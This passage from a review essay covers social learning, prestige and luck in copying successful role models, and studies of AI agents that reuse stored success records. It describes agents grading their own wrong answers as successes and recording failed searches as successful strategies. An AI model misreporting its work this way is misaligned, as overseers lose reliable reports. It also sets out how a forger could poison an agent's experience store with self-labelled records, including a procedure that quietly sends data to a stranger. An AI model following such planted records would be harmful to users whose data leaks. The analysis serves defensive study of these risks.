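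Average fitness would be highest, at about 1.67, if 60% copied. But an individual learner in that population could still gain by becoming a copier, and each new copier makes everyone else's information slightly older.

Rogers pointed out that the copiers in his model don't prefer successful role models or useful behaviours, never improve on what they copy, and don't consider the quality of their information before deciding to copy. Researchers have since tried changing these assumptions.

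Suppose first that copiers can recognise someone whose behaviour suited the previous generation's environment, and always copy that person. Their fitness is then 1.9 however many of them there are, as long as somebody finds the new behaviour after each change. This is a large improvement, but copiers are still fitter than explorers, so explorers become rarer until there are sometimes none left to discover what works. Rogers' argument then applies again, because it requires only that copying eventually becomes worse than individual learning when nobody explores.

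In *Critical Social Learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a more lasting solution, the critical social learner, who copies first and switches to individual learning if the result is unsatisfactory. In the example above, a critical learner who enters Rogers' population at its equilibrium copies a suitable behaviour 75% of the time and explores the other 25%, losing 0.5 fitness each time. If noticing failures does not reduce her fitness, her average fitness is 2 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.875, so critical learners spread. Once everyone learns this way, copying fails only when the environment has just changed, which happens in 5% of generations, and average fitness rises to 1.975.

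*When does selection favor learning from the old?* states the general condition that culture raises a population's fitness only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. Critical learners meet this condition because they explore only when a copied behaviour fails, but they must be able to tell that it has failed.

An agent that copies a recorded success may be unable to tell that the record is out of date. The record can describe a website or file format that has since changed, even though its success label was correct when written. If the old steps now cause an error, the agent can start again, but if they produce a plausible but wrong table of figures, it has no reason to.

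*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) extends the model to people who learn from AI systems that have learned from people. Its preliminary simulations suggest that judging when to learn from the system matters a great deal. Users can make that judgement, or developers can build it into the system.

### Luck at the top

Even when information is fresh, the most successful person may not be the best one to copy. In a 2012 model by the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, the top performers are, on average, less skilled than the people just below them.

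The model assumes that success can make further success more likely. Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* uses Microsoft as an example. An introduction to IBM's chairman gave the company an early foothold, and customers later chose its products because they needed compatibility with what everyone else used. In Denrell and Liu's simulation, as reported by the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, five million players each played 50 rounds, and success in one round made success in the next more likely. Players differed both in skill and in how strongly one round affected the next. The most skilled players averaged about 40 successes, and above that number, average skill fell as successes rose.

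The player with the most wins can be a worse one to copy than a player with fewer wins if each win makes the next more likely. Suppose a steady player wins each round with probability 0.8, whatever happened before. A streaky player has a 50% chance in the first round, then a 99% chance after a win and a 1% chance after a loss. The probability of winning all 50 rounds is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, for the steady player and 0.5 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 31%, for the streaky one. The probability of winning exactly 40 is about 14% for the steady player and less than 1% for the streaky one. If the two kinds are equally common, someone with 50 wins is almost certainly streaky, and therefore a worse player than someone with 40 wins, who is almost certainly steady.

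*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes the same pattern in pop music. In an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008, acts that had reached the top 20 averaged between 40th and 45th place with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted results. A top-20 hit often depends on a wave of popularity that the artist can't repeat, as with PSY's "Gangnam Style".

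In Denrell and Liu's model, the top performers are worse on average than some less successful ones, so copying them is a mistake even for a learner who expects some of their success to be luck. This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Why the tails come apart*, a forum post, makes the weaker point that people who are extreme on a predictor, such as height, are seldom equally extreme on the outcome it predicts, such as skill at basketball, though the tallest players could still be the best on average. Denrell and Liu's result requires luck that builds on itself. Liu and Tsay accept that in other settings the most successful people can be both luckier and better than the rest, and then copying them still makes sense.

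Keeping only the long-term survivors does not always remove the lucky ones. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with a skill of either 0 or 1. A firm's performance was its skill plus a fixed amount of luck set at its founding. In each period, new firms replaced the worst 10%. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck followed a long-tailed distribution, in which enormous values are much more common, the share rose at first and then fell almost to its starting level of 50%. In this case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

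The reason is how strongly a firm's performance indicates its skill. If skilled and unskilled firms are equally common at the start, the two distributions in the simulation imply these odds that a firm at a given level of performance is skilled.

| Performance | Bell-curve luck | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.0 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 5 | 90 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | About 13,000 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

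A performance of 10 is almost impossible under the bell curve without skill. Under the long-tailed distribution, it takes enormous luck with or without skill, and one extra point of skill makes little difference. Only firms with extreme performance survive for 100 periods, so under the long-tailed distribution their survival is mostly evidence of luck.

Copying the successful no longer misled firms when Denrell and colleagues gave each firm new luck in every period, because a firm then had to do well many times. The same reasoning applies to an experience store that keeps its highest-scoring records and deletes the rest. If the system scores each record only once, a lucky score protects it permanently. Rerunning the recorded procedure on new tasks would give a bad record more chances to fail.

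### Theories that only seem successful

The models so far assume that learners can see how well others have done. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) studied what happens when learners can see only others' apparent success. They ran 2,301 simulations of scientific communities, each with 20 to 200 scientists.

In Louis and Dubova's model, simulated scientists explore an artificial world with three to eight variables, in which patches of regular pattern lie in random noise. Each scientist runs experiments and fits a theory, which is a small neural network, to the results. They also exchange data and copy parts of each other's theories. The scientists can see only a theory's *perceived* success, which is how well it fits the data they have collected. Louis and Dubova also measured its *actual* success, which is how well it predicts fresh samples from the world.

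In Louis and Dubova's model, scientists with worse-looking theories are more likely to copy, and a setting called the temperature determines how strongly they prefer better-looking ones. A lower temperature means stronger success bias. A theory that leads its rival by one point gets 1.1 times the rival's weight at a temperature of 10, and 7.4 times at a temperature of 0.5. Louis and Dubova varied this and the other settings at random, then correlated the strength of success bias with the outcomes. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is none.

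| Quality of theories | Correlation with success bias |
|---|---|
| Perceived, on average | 0.17 |
| Actual, on average | −0.05 |
| Actual, best quarter | −0.57 |
| Actual, worst quarter | 0.36 |

Strong success bias made theories look better on average but hardly changed their actual average quality. It improved the worst theories and lowered the quality of the best.

Part of the explanation is that scientists who all copy the same few theories stop trying others. In communities with strong success bias, the median distance between the predictions of scientists working on the same problem was 5.5, compared with 20.7 in communities with weak success bias. Copying a better theory helps a scientist who has a poor one, but the community's best theory improves only if someone tries something new, because there is no better theory to copy.

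Scientists also misjudge which theories are good. A larger neural network can overfit, which means it memorises the noise in its data and so fits the collected results very well but new ones badly. With the largest networks, the scientists chose whom to copy no better than at random. A community with strong success bias gathers around theories whose fit to the collected results is misleadingly good, while a community without success bias ignores that fit.

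Better judgement solves only part of the problem. Among communities that were good at recognising quality, those with strong success bias still had worse top theories (median error 87.5) than those with no success bias (67.7).

Louis and Dubova then searched automatically for the social settings that gave the highest perceived success. The search selected strong success bias and the largest networks available. Compared with randomly chosen settings, these settings ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success.

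The simulated scientists overestimated their theories even when they never copied anyone, so copying made the illusion worse but didn't create it. The study also used only one kind of artificial world, and its scientists could hold only one theory at a time. Everyone in a community had the same degree of success bias, whereas a real community might benefit from a mixture. The correlations therefore don't predict how large the effect would be among real scientists or AI agents.

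The trade-off probably applies more widely than the exact numbers do. Louis and Dubova expect success bias to be harmful when finding the best solution matters most, and more useful when avoiding failures matters most. For example, an agent that files routine expense claims may do well to copy what worked before, while an agent that searches for a new drug needs to keep trying other approaches.

### Adding a forger

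In all these models, role models are honest about what they have done. Egozi and Ram mention that people with many followers but little skill may draw attention to their followers, which is a first step away from that honesty. A forger goes further and invents the evidence. The three calculations below are original illustrations with invented numbers.

**How many forgeries make copying a bad bet.** Suppose that copying a genuine record gains an agent *g*, compared with doing the task without it, and that copying a forged record loses it *L*. If a fraction *f* of the records it copies are forged, its average gain is (1 − *f*)*g* − *fL*. Copying pays only if

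*f* < *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If copying a genuine record saves one hour of work and copying a forged one causes nine hours of repairs, copying saves time on average only when fewer than 10% of the copied records are forged. If the repairs take 99 hours, the limit is 1%. A developer who restricts what the agent can damage, so that repairs never take more than an hour, raises the limit to 50%.

The share of forgeries among the records that the agent copies matters more than their share of the whole store, and security researchers can measure it. A forger can raise this share by writing records that resemble common requests, so that the agent retrieves them more often. If ten records in a store of 1,000 are forged, and the agent retrieves each of them 20 times as often as a genuine one, forgeries make up 1% of the store but 17% of what the agent copies.

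Suppose half of all genuine procedures are good, and a judge labels 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones as successes. Of 100 genuine records, the judge would label 45 good ones and 10 bad ones as successes, so a labelled record is good 45/55, or about 82%, of the time.

Now suppose that 30 of every 100 records are forged, and all the forgeries describe bad procedures and carry the label. The 70 genuine records include 35 good procedures, of which 31.5 on average have the label, and 35 bad ones, of which 7 do. Only 31.5 / (31.5 + 7 + 30) = 46% of labelled records then describe good procedures.

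In this example, stopping people from bypassing the judge helps more than making the judge perfect. A judge that never made a mistake about a genuine record would raise the share of labelled records that are good only to 35/65 = 54%, because the forger writes the label without consulting the judge. If forged records had to go through the original, imperfect judge, only 6 of the 30 would get the label, and 71% of labelled records would be good.

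A role model can mislead learners by inventing copiers. In the earlier example from Egozi and Ram's model, with equal weight on success and popularity, the first learner chose the better of two role models with probability 2/3. Suppose the worse one invents three earlier copiers. Each adds 0.5 to that role model's pull, raising it from 0.25 to 1.75, while the better one's pull stays at 0.5. The probability of choosing the better role model falls to 0.5 / 2.25 = 2/9, or 22%.

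The three fakes lower the better role model's expected share of all later copiers to 2/9, by the same rule that kept it at 2/3 before. Real learners who follow the fake crowd then make it look more convincing. Without any fakes, the first three learners would all choose the worse role model in one group out of seven. The forger gives the worse role model that lead in every group.

The damage depends on how much weight learners give to popularity. If they gave success nine times as much weight as popularity, the better role model would have a 55% chance of being copied with the same three fakes. Learners who looked only at success would be unaffected, but they would need a way to see it for themselves.

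### The cost of faking success

The three calculations take the number of forgeries as given, but that number depends on what forgers stand to gain. If a forger gains *v* each time someone copies a forgery and expects *n* people to copy it, forging is worthwhile whenever it costs less than *nv*. If the forger gains $10 per copier and expects 100 copiers, an indicator that costs less than $1,000 to fake will attract forgers.

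The more reliable an indicator is, the more people use it, which increases *n* and makes faking it more tempting. An accurate indicator may therefore become inaccurate once everyone relies on it. A shared experience store worsens this because many agents can copy a single forged record.

A sign of success that is hard to produce is more reliable only if it is harder for forgers than for honest people. A hunter who has killed a deer can show it to the village with almost no extra effort, while a hunter who has not must find a deer somewhere. Nakata and colleagues similarly argue that generosity, which tends to bring prestige, is a good sign of success because people with little wealth can't easily give much away. Job titles and clothes are easier to notice but less reliable.

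By this standard, a success label that anyone with access to the store can write is about the weakest indicator possible, because a forger can add one as easily as an honest user can. If a trusted system had to sign each label, a forger would first have to break into that system or steal its signing key. Rerunning the procedure before trusting it would also make forgery harder, because the forged procedure would have to work.

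Someone who forges a record of success may be willing to include a procedure that works. For example, a procedure can clean a table of sales figures correctly and also send a copy of the table to a stranger. If the test checks only the cleaned table, the procedure passes, and an agent that imitates it copies both steps.

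## Whom people copy, in experiments and in the field

In Egozi and Ram's model, one number sets how much weight learners give to success and how much to popularity. Experimenters can look for the balance in real people by showing them both kinds of information and recording whom they copy.

### An arrowhead game with random popularity

In *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning* (Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi, 2012), 113 students at the University of Missouri played prehistoric hunters in a computer game. Each player designed an arrowhead and hunted with it. The closer the design came to a hidden ideal, the more calories the hunt brought in, up to 1,000. The game had three seasons of 30 hunts each. Between hunts, players could keep their arrowhead, give up 167 calories to change it by trial and error, or copy one of five others without giving up any.

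Players who wanted to copy could first see how many seconds other people had supposedly spent looking at an arrowhead. In the third season they could also see recent hunting scores. The other people were invented, and a computer had picked the viewing times at random, so a long viewing time was no evidence of a good arrowhead. The researchers analysed only the 73% of players who said afterwards that they had believed the story.

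Players tended to copy arrowheads that had apparently attracted more attention. Each extra second of viewing time raised the odds of copying by about 2% to 5%, although the effect was statistically significant for only two of the four arrowheads that the researchers compared with the fifth. In the third season, viewing times predicted players' choices about as well as the scores did. Atkisson and colleagues concluded that people used both kinds of information equally, perhaps because they rely on prestige in everyday life.

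The third-season result is weaker evidence than it seems. If players had used both viewing times and scores, a prediction based on both should have been clearly better than a prediction based on one. It was hardly better, as one would expect if players paid little attention to either. Jiménez and Mesoudi also point out that players had only viewing times to go on in the previous two seasons, so they may have kept using them out of habit.

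The game gives clearer evidence about when people copy. Players mostly copied after a run of hunts that went worse than usual for them.

### Choosing between scores and popularity

*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which popularity was real rather than invented by the researchers. They recruited 269 people online and put them in 30 groups of up to ten to take a quiz of 100 two-choice questions on geography, art, languages and the weights of objects. Instead of answering a question, a participant could click "Ask Someone Else" and copy another group member's answer. Anyone who scored over 85% won $20.

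A participant's prestige was the number of times others had copied them during the first 40 questions. For the last 60, participants who wanted to copy had to choose which of two facts about the other group members to see, and the facts available differed between groups.

| What copiers saw in the first 40 questions | What they could choose to see in the last 60 | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|
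| Random player numbers | Player numbers or times copied | Times copied, but not reliably |
| Scores | Player numbers or times copied | Times copied |
| Scores | Scores or times copied | Scores |

People preferred scores when they could get them. When they couldn't, they used popularity, which in those groups reflected the choices of people who had seen the scores. In an earlier version of the study in Finland, participants guessed hidden patterns. When they had to pay to see how well others had done, they relied on popularity as much as when it was the only information available. This fits Henrich and Gil-White's theory that prestige is an easily obtained substitute for information about success.

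It is less clear whether people ignore popularity when it is uninformative. In the groups that began with random player numbers, the earlier copiers had known nothing about anyone's ability, so a player's number of copiers was no guide to skill. Participants still tended to favour players with more copiers, and the range of plausible estimates only just included no preference. A larger study might find that people copy popular players even when the earlier copiers knew nothing about ability.

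The three best players in the experiment, who each scored over 90%, all happened to be in these groups, and other members copied them only two, three and five times. Prestige was a guide to skill only when somebody could see who was skilled. In 16 of the 20 groups that had seen scores, members copied at least one person more than ten times, but this happened in only two of the ten groups that had not.

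Seeing scores or useful popularity information did not reliably improve people's results. The groups with this information averaged just under 70%, compared with 67% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason may be that people seldom copied. Even where scores remained visible, they copied on only 15% of the later questions. If copying raised someone's chance of a correct answer from 65% to 85%, doing it on 15% of questions would raise their total score by three percentage points. In the groups with useful information, participants who copied more scored higher, but they chose how often to copy, so other differences between them might explain this.

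### Experts outside their field

Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, used a similar quiz with 397 people to test Henrich and Gil-White's prediction that prestige carries over between fields. Participants first copied each other based on scores in the current topic. Later they had to choose between two measures of popularity, such as how often others had copied a player on art questions and how often on all questions.

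Participants strongly preferred popularity in the topic at hand, followed by popularity across the whole quiz, then popularity in a different topic, and last a random player number. So they gave some weight to prestige from another field, but only when they had nothing better.

Preferring specialists was not always the best policy. The researchers measured how well people's scores in the first part of the quiz predicted their scores on each topic in the second.

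| Topic in the second part | Correlation with earlier score on the same topic | Correlation with earlier score on all topics |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Weights | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Languages | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Geography | 0.47 | 0.59 |

For geography, the overall score was a better guide than the topic score. It came from 60 questions, while each topic score came from 15, so luck affected it less. Participants had no way to discover this because they received no feedback on their answers.

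Young children also distinguish between fields. In *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (2012), Chudek, Heller and colleagues showed 23 children, mostly aged three and four, a video of two adults playing with a toy while two bystanders watched only one of them for ten seconds. The children then saw each adult use another toy, choose food and drink, and name an object. The odds of the children copying an adult were 2.4 times higher if the bystanders had watched her.

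In a second experiment with 48 children, the bystanders watched one adult either using objects or eating and drinking. Children copied her 69% of the time when the later test was of the same kind and 52% of the time, about chance, when it was of the other kind. Few children could say whom the bystanders had been looking at. Both samples were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that what looks like prestige bias in children up to about five may come from older and more general mechanisms that people share with other animals. For example, children might follow the bystanders' gaze to one adult and so remember her better. Chudek and colleagues reply that, if so, the children should have copied her in both kinds of test.

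Brand and colleagues suggest that people take medical advice from athletes because they may not know enough to tell which fields are related. Someone unfamiliar with science may ask a biologist about physics, while a scientist would look for a physicist. The quiz made its topics unusually easy to tell apart, because it labelled them clearly and let everyone try them first.

### Copying the useless steps

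The hunter's apprentice who copies the carrots and the charcoal is copying steps that do nothing. Psychologists call this overimitation, and children do it readily. If they did it more when copying prestigious or successful people, that would explain how useless habits spread from admired people.

In *Unselective Overimitators*, Chudek, Baron and Birch (2016) tested 161 children aged two to seven. The children saw one adult get better rewards, or more attention from bystanders, than another. Both adults then performed unnecessary actions on transparent devices. The children tended to pick the favoured adult when asked who was smarter, but they copied both adults' unnecessary actions equally often.

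An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe how Nicola McGuigan showed five-year-olds a video of someone getting a sticker out of a transparent box, using some unnecessary steps. The children copied more of those steps from their head teacher than from a visiting researcher or a stranger. But a head teacher is also familiar to pupils and has authority over them, so the children may have been obeying her.

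In the experiment reported in *Selective copying of the majority*, four- to six-year-olds tended to copy what most demonstrators did, but not when the majority's method included an irrelevant step.

These results are evidence against the idea that prestige makes children copy everything. They are weaker evidence about the apprentice, because prestige should matter most when the purpose of each step is hidden. A child looking into a transparent box can see that removing a bolt doesn't free the sticker, but nobody can tell by looking at an arrow whether a third feather makes it fly straighter.

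People also pay less attention to prestige when they can judge the material themselves. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study by Alberto Acerbi and Jamshid Tehrani in which participants liked quotations equally well whether they were credited to famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh, or to invented ones. In Berl's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Prestige*, participants heard made-up creation stories in high- or low-prestige accents and then retold them. The accent's prestige affected how much they recalled, but the story's content, such as information about survival or social relationships, had a larger effect. However, people may remember a story without acting on it, and neither experiment gave participants a practical reason to find an expert.

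### Whether admired people are skilled

To find out whether admired people are good at what they do, researchers need separate measures of admiration and skill, and skill can be very hard to measure.

The blog post *Success or Prestige?* (2009), from Cognition and Culture, discusses an analysis by the anthropologists Kim Hill and Keith Kintigh of more than 14,000 days of hunting by Ache men in Paraguay. An Ache hunter brings home game on about half the days, but Hill and Kintigh calculated that it takes 260 days of records to estimate his average catch to within 20%. For !Kung hunters in southern Africa, who succeed less often, it takes more than 600 days.

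Skill is even harder to judge from kills when hunters pursue big game. Suppose one hunter makes a large kill on 3% of days and another on 2%. After 100 days of hunting, the better hunter will have made more kills only about 59% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two will be tied or the worse hunter will be ahead.

Hill and Kintigh suggest that learners who can't distinguish hunters by skill may go by prestige. But if nobody can tell who is skilled, it is hard to see how prestige would reflect skill. In the comments on the post, Dan Sperber notes that some diviners have a reputation for being more reliable than others, so a reputation for success can have no basis in fact. Two other commenters doubt that learners need to find the best hunter. Olivier Morin says learners can learn from many people and keep what works for them, and Christophe Heintz says they may understand why one method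 works better than another.

Stibbard-Hawkes, Attenborough and Marlowe (2018), in *A Noisy Signal*, looked for skills they could test directly among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, some of whom still get most of their food by hunting and gathering. Hadza men usually hunt alone and eat some of their catch before they return. Neighbours therefore judge a man partly by what he brings home, which depends on his generosity as well as his skill.

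Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues asked 89 people to rank hunters from a sample of 72. They then tested the hunters' aim with nine arrows at distances of up to 30 metres, their strength in drawing a bow, their knowledge of animal calls and their eyesight. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, men with better reputations did better on the first three tests but not on eyesight. This is some of the best evidence that prestige reflects real ability, because the researchers measured ability without asking anyone's opinion. Still, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues consider reputation too noisy for hunting to reliably advertise a man's qualities.

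Other field studies used measures that are harder to interpret. Jiménez and Mesoudi review two 2008 studies of the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. In one, Victoria Reyes-García and colleagues asked villagers to list the important men and say why they were important. About 72% of the nominations went to men with formal positions, and only 2.5% were for knowledge. Men named for their personal qualities knew no more about medicinal plants than others. But asking who is "important" mixes power with prestige. The researchers also treated the most common answer about each plant as correct, although the majority might have been wrong.

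In the other Tsimane study, Christopher von Rueden and colleagues found that better hunters received much more respect. But hunting was becoming less important, and good hunters had no more influence than others when the village settled disputes. People with more influence tended to have more schooling and speak fluent Spanish. The respect for hunters may date from a time when hunting mattered more. Someone who used respect to choose a role model would find a skilled hunter, but perhaps not a person with the skills that now help people most.

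In Fiji, Joseph Henrich and James Broesch asked people in three villages whom they would go to for advice on fishing, growing yams and medicinal plants. Villagers were more likely to choose someone as a teacher in one area if others considered that person successful in another. This seems to support the idea that prestige carries over between areas, and that people with prestige are worth learning from.

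Jiménez and Mesoudi object that the study, like several others, measured perceived success instead of actual skill. If a village overrates a confident man who fishes badly, people will name him both as a good fisherman and as someone to learn from. The two sets of answers will agree even though he has little to teach. Such a study can show that people choose teachers they believe to be successful, but not that the belief is true, which is what makes prestige bias useful.

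The field evidence also suggests that prestigious people are only some of the teachers who matter. Fijian women learn which foods to avoid during pregnancy mainly from mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law. Almost a quarter said they had also learned from women known locally as wise. Honey collectors in southern India learn most of their skills from relatives, and successful collectors become more important as learners get older. A famous expert may have little time to teach, whereas relatives are nearby and willing.

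### Signs that are easy to fake

Prestige brings enough benefits to give people a reason to fake it. In *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities. Participants named the people they considered prestigious and played games in which they could give money to particular neighbours, take it from them or pay to punish them. More prestigious people had more friends, inspired more trust and received more money, and others exploited and punished them less often. The researchers did not test whether participants copied prestigious people.

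How hard prestige is to fake depends on whether learners judge it by first-order cues, such as a person's manner or clothes, or by second-order cues, meaning how other learners treat that person.

Some first-order cues are easy to produce. Anyone can sound confident, and groups often give higher rank to people who do. Other cues, such as inherited wealth, can be genuine without reflecting skill. Smith, Olkhov and colleagues (2017) found the link described in their title, *Hadza Men With Lower Voice Pitch Have a Better Hunting Reputation*. Men with deeper voices might be better hunters, or their voices might merely make people think they are.

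Even a genuine qualification can lend weight to bad advice. Jiménez and Mesoudi mention an exploratory analysis in which anti-vaccination messages from doctors had an especially strong influence on people's decisions.

Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that second-order cues keep changing as learners change their minds, and consider them much harder to fake. That is plausible in a village, where a man who wants to look admired has to get real people to gather round him, but less so on a screen, where a crowd may be only a number. In the arrowhead game, the researchers used a random-number generator to fake the attention of a whole group, and nearly three-quarters of the players believed it.

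### What happens after someone fakes popularity

Two large online experiments tracked the effects of false popularity over time. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts ran a website where 12,207 people could listen to songs by unknown bands, see how often others had downloaded each song, and download the ones they liked. Once real download counts had built up, Salganik and Watts reversed the ranking for some visitors, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. Later downloads added to the false counts.

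For most songs, the false popularity became real, because people downloaded songs that seemed popular and neglected the rest. But the very best songs recovered in the long run. The deception also made popularity a poorer guide to which songs people liked when they judged for themselves, and it led visitors to download fewer songs overall.

The best songs recovered, whereas in Egozi and Ram's model a few invented copiers permanently lower the better role model's expected share. The results differ because visitors to the music site could listen to songs before downloading them, and they downloaded good enough songs despite their low counts.

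In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor describe a five-month experiment on a news site where users voted comments up or down. They randomly gave some of about 100,000 new comments a single false vote. A false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average.

False downvotes on a comment had no such lasting effect. They led some users to vote the comment down, but also led others to vote it up, which cancelled out the damage. Someone who fakes success is adding unearned praise, which readers let grow instead of correcting, so this asymmetry works in the faker's favour.

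Popularity on these sites is not quite prestige. People who download a song don't defer to the band or hope to learn its skills, and a vote for a comment may only express agreement. A mistaken download also does little harm. People might check a reputation more carefully when a bad choice could waste years, as it could for an apprentice choosing a hunter to learn from.

Checking was unusually easy in both experiments, since a visitor can judge a song in a few minutes and a comment in seconds, yet much of the false popularity survived. A hunter's neighbours, by contrast, may need hundreds of days to discover that his reputation is undeserved. Salganik and Watts could assign false rankings at random, so they can say that the rankings caused the extra downloads. Anthropologists can't assign hunting reputations at random, so they can't easily tell whether a young man copies a hunter because people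 admire the hunter or because the hunter is his uncle.

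## Controlled tests of agents that copy recorded successes

Copying is easier to test in AI agents than in people because researchers can give identical agents different records to learn from.

### Choosing which runs to store

Xiong and colleagues ran three agents through long series of tasks. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about health records, one planned a car's path in 2,000 traffic situations, and one identified the type of attack in 1,200 samples of network traffic. Most tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, but the driving results were similar with two larger models.

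Each agent started with 100 to 180 records. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for adding new ones and measured how many tasks each agent got right.

| Runs added to the store | Health records | Driving | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those an automatic judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched a known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

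Agents that stored every run did worse than agents that stored nothing new, although the difference was tiny in network security. Agents that stored only runs with confirmed answers did best on all three tasks.

The automatic judges made many mistakes. For health records, a run counted as a success if the agent itself declared the task finished. The agent added about 1,780 runs to the store but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of its recorded successes were failures. In driving, a language model checked whether the planned path roughly headed for the goal, stayed on the road and avoided collisions. At least a quarter of the paths it approved missed the researchers' accuracy standard.

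These mistakes hurt the driving agent more than the health-records agent. The health-records agent still answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as it did with its starting records alone, while the driving agent did slightly worse. One possible reason is that code with a wrong final answer can still contain useful parts, such as the right way to look up a patient, while a bad driving path contains little that is useful to copy.

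### How errors spread through a store

Experience-following, which means imitating the records of similar tasks, spreads errors as well as good solutions. Xiong and colleagues measured this imitation in the health-records agent by comparing each new question with the most similar stored one, then comparing the two answers with a program that detects plagiarised code. As the number of stored records grew, the agent found closer matches, and its answers became more like the recorded ones.

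This correlation alone doesn't prove that the agent copies, because similar questions tend to have similar answers. In a second, more convincing test, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records as before but replaced the recorded paths with correct ones. The agent immediately planned better.

When the agent stored everything or relied on the automatic judge, the gap between copying its own records and copying corrected ones grew over time. Each copied mistake could enter the store and mislead the agent again. When the agent stored only confirmed successes, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks its own records were slightly more useful than the corrected ones.

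Some records passed the check but still misled agents. Their tasks looked like the new task, but their solutions were of little use for it. In the 2026 version of the study, Xiong and colleagues call these records "seemingly correct". A judge can hardly catch them when they are added to the store, because the problem appears only when an agent applies them to a different task.

Xiong and colleagues therefore also judged records by later results. They deleted a record if an agent had retrieved it at least five times and had done badly, on average, on the tasks it was retrieved for.

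| How the system judged success | Health records | Driving | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Known answers, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Automatic judge, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Automatic judge, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

Deleting records helped all three agents when the system had known answers. With the automatic judge, deletion made two of the three worse, because the judge's mistakes sometimes led the system to delete good records.

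Another policy kept records that agents had retrieved often and deleted those they had rarely used. This reduced the health-records store from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. No agent became noticeably more accurate under this policy, so a record's popularity was useful mainly for saving space.

Xiong and colleagues report that selective adding and deleting beat storing everything by about 10 percentage points on average. With both kinds of deletion, the average gain was about 17 points when known answers served as the judge, but only 4 or 5 with the automatic judge.

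### Agents that grade their own work

In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions and had them grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%.

A stronger judge did not solve the problem. When GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini regraded Haiku's answers, they tended to overrate the same wrong answers Haiku had. Adding a third model to form a panel didn't help either. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Judges that make similar errors add little independent evidence, like learners who follow each other to the same hunter. A checker that looked up outside sources did much better. Its grades had a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, compared with 0.29 for GPT-5.4, and its errors were almost unrelated to Haiku's.

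Asadolahi and colleagues also tested an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. For each of 1,534 questions, the agent retrieved the four most similar past cases and the grades it had given itself on them. It answered 54.0% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 52.4% for the same agent without stored cases.

In an improved version, the system removed the success label from suspicious records, including queries that had crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. Accuracy rose to 56.9%. The system did not rewrite the records or use the labels to decide which ones to retrieve, so the gain suggests that the success label itself influences the agent. Asadolahi and colleagues ran this comparison only twice, but the improved version did better both times.

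They also measured how wrong labels build up. If a share *p* of the trusted records are wrong, the agent's error rate is approximately

*e* = 0.32 + 0.38*p*.

The agent approves 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. The share of newly approved answers that are wrong is therefore

0.76*e* / (0.76*e* + 0.90(1 − *e*)).

If the store starts with only correct records, the agent gets 32% of questions wrong, and 28% of the answers it approves are wrong. Once 28% of the stored records are wrong, the agent gets 43% of questions wrong, and 39% of the answers it approves next are wrong. The share of wrong records eventually levels off at about 45%, close to the 42% that Asadolahi and colleagues found in the real store. Hard questions might explain some of the link between wrong records and new errors, but the link also held among questions of similar difficulty.

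An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from a correct result. *Hippo* (2026) gives an example from GitLab, a site where programmers share code. In one task, the agent had to find which of a user's projects had more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was that none did. The system stored the advice to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks, some projects did pass, but the agent retrieved this advice and answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each task. A later version stored steps for sorting the projects and checking their stars, and it succeeded every time. The developers had changed two parts of the system, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

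Agents can also draw bad advice from failures. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that tries to pay for a booking change with travel certificates, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes an agent that used up all its allowed steps on an exhaustive search, then recorded the search as a successful strategy.

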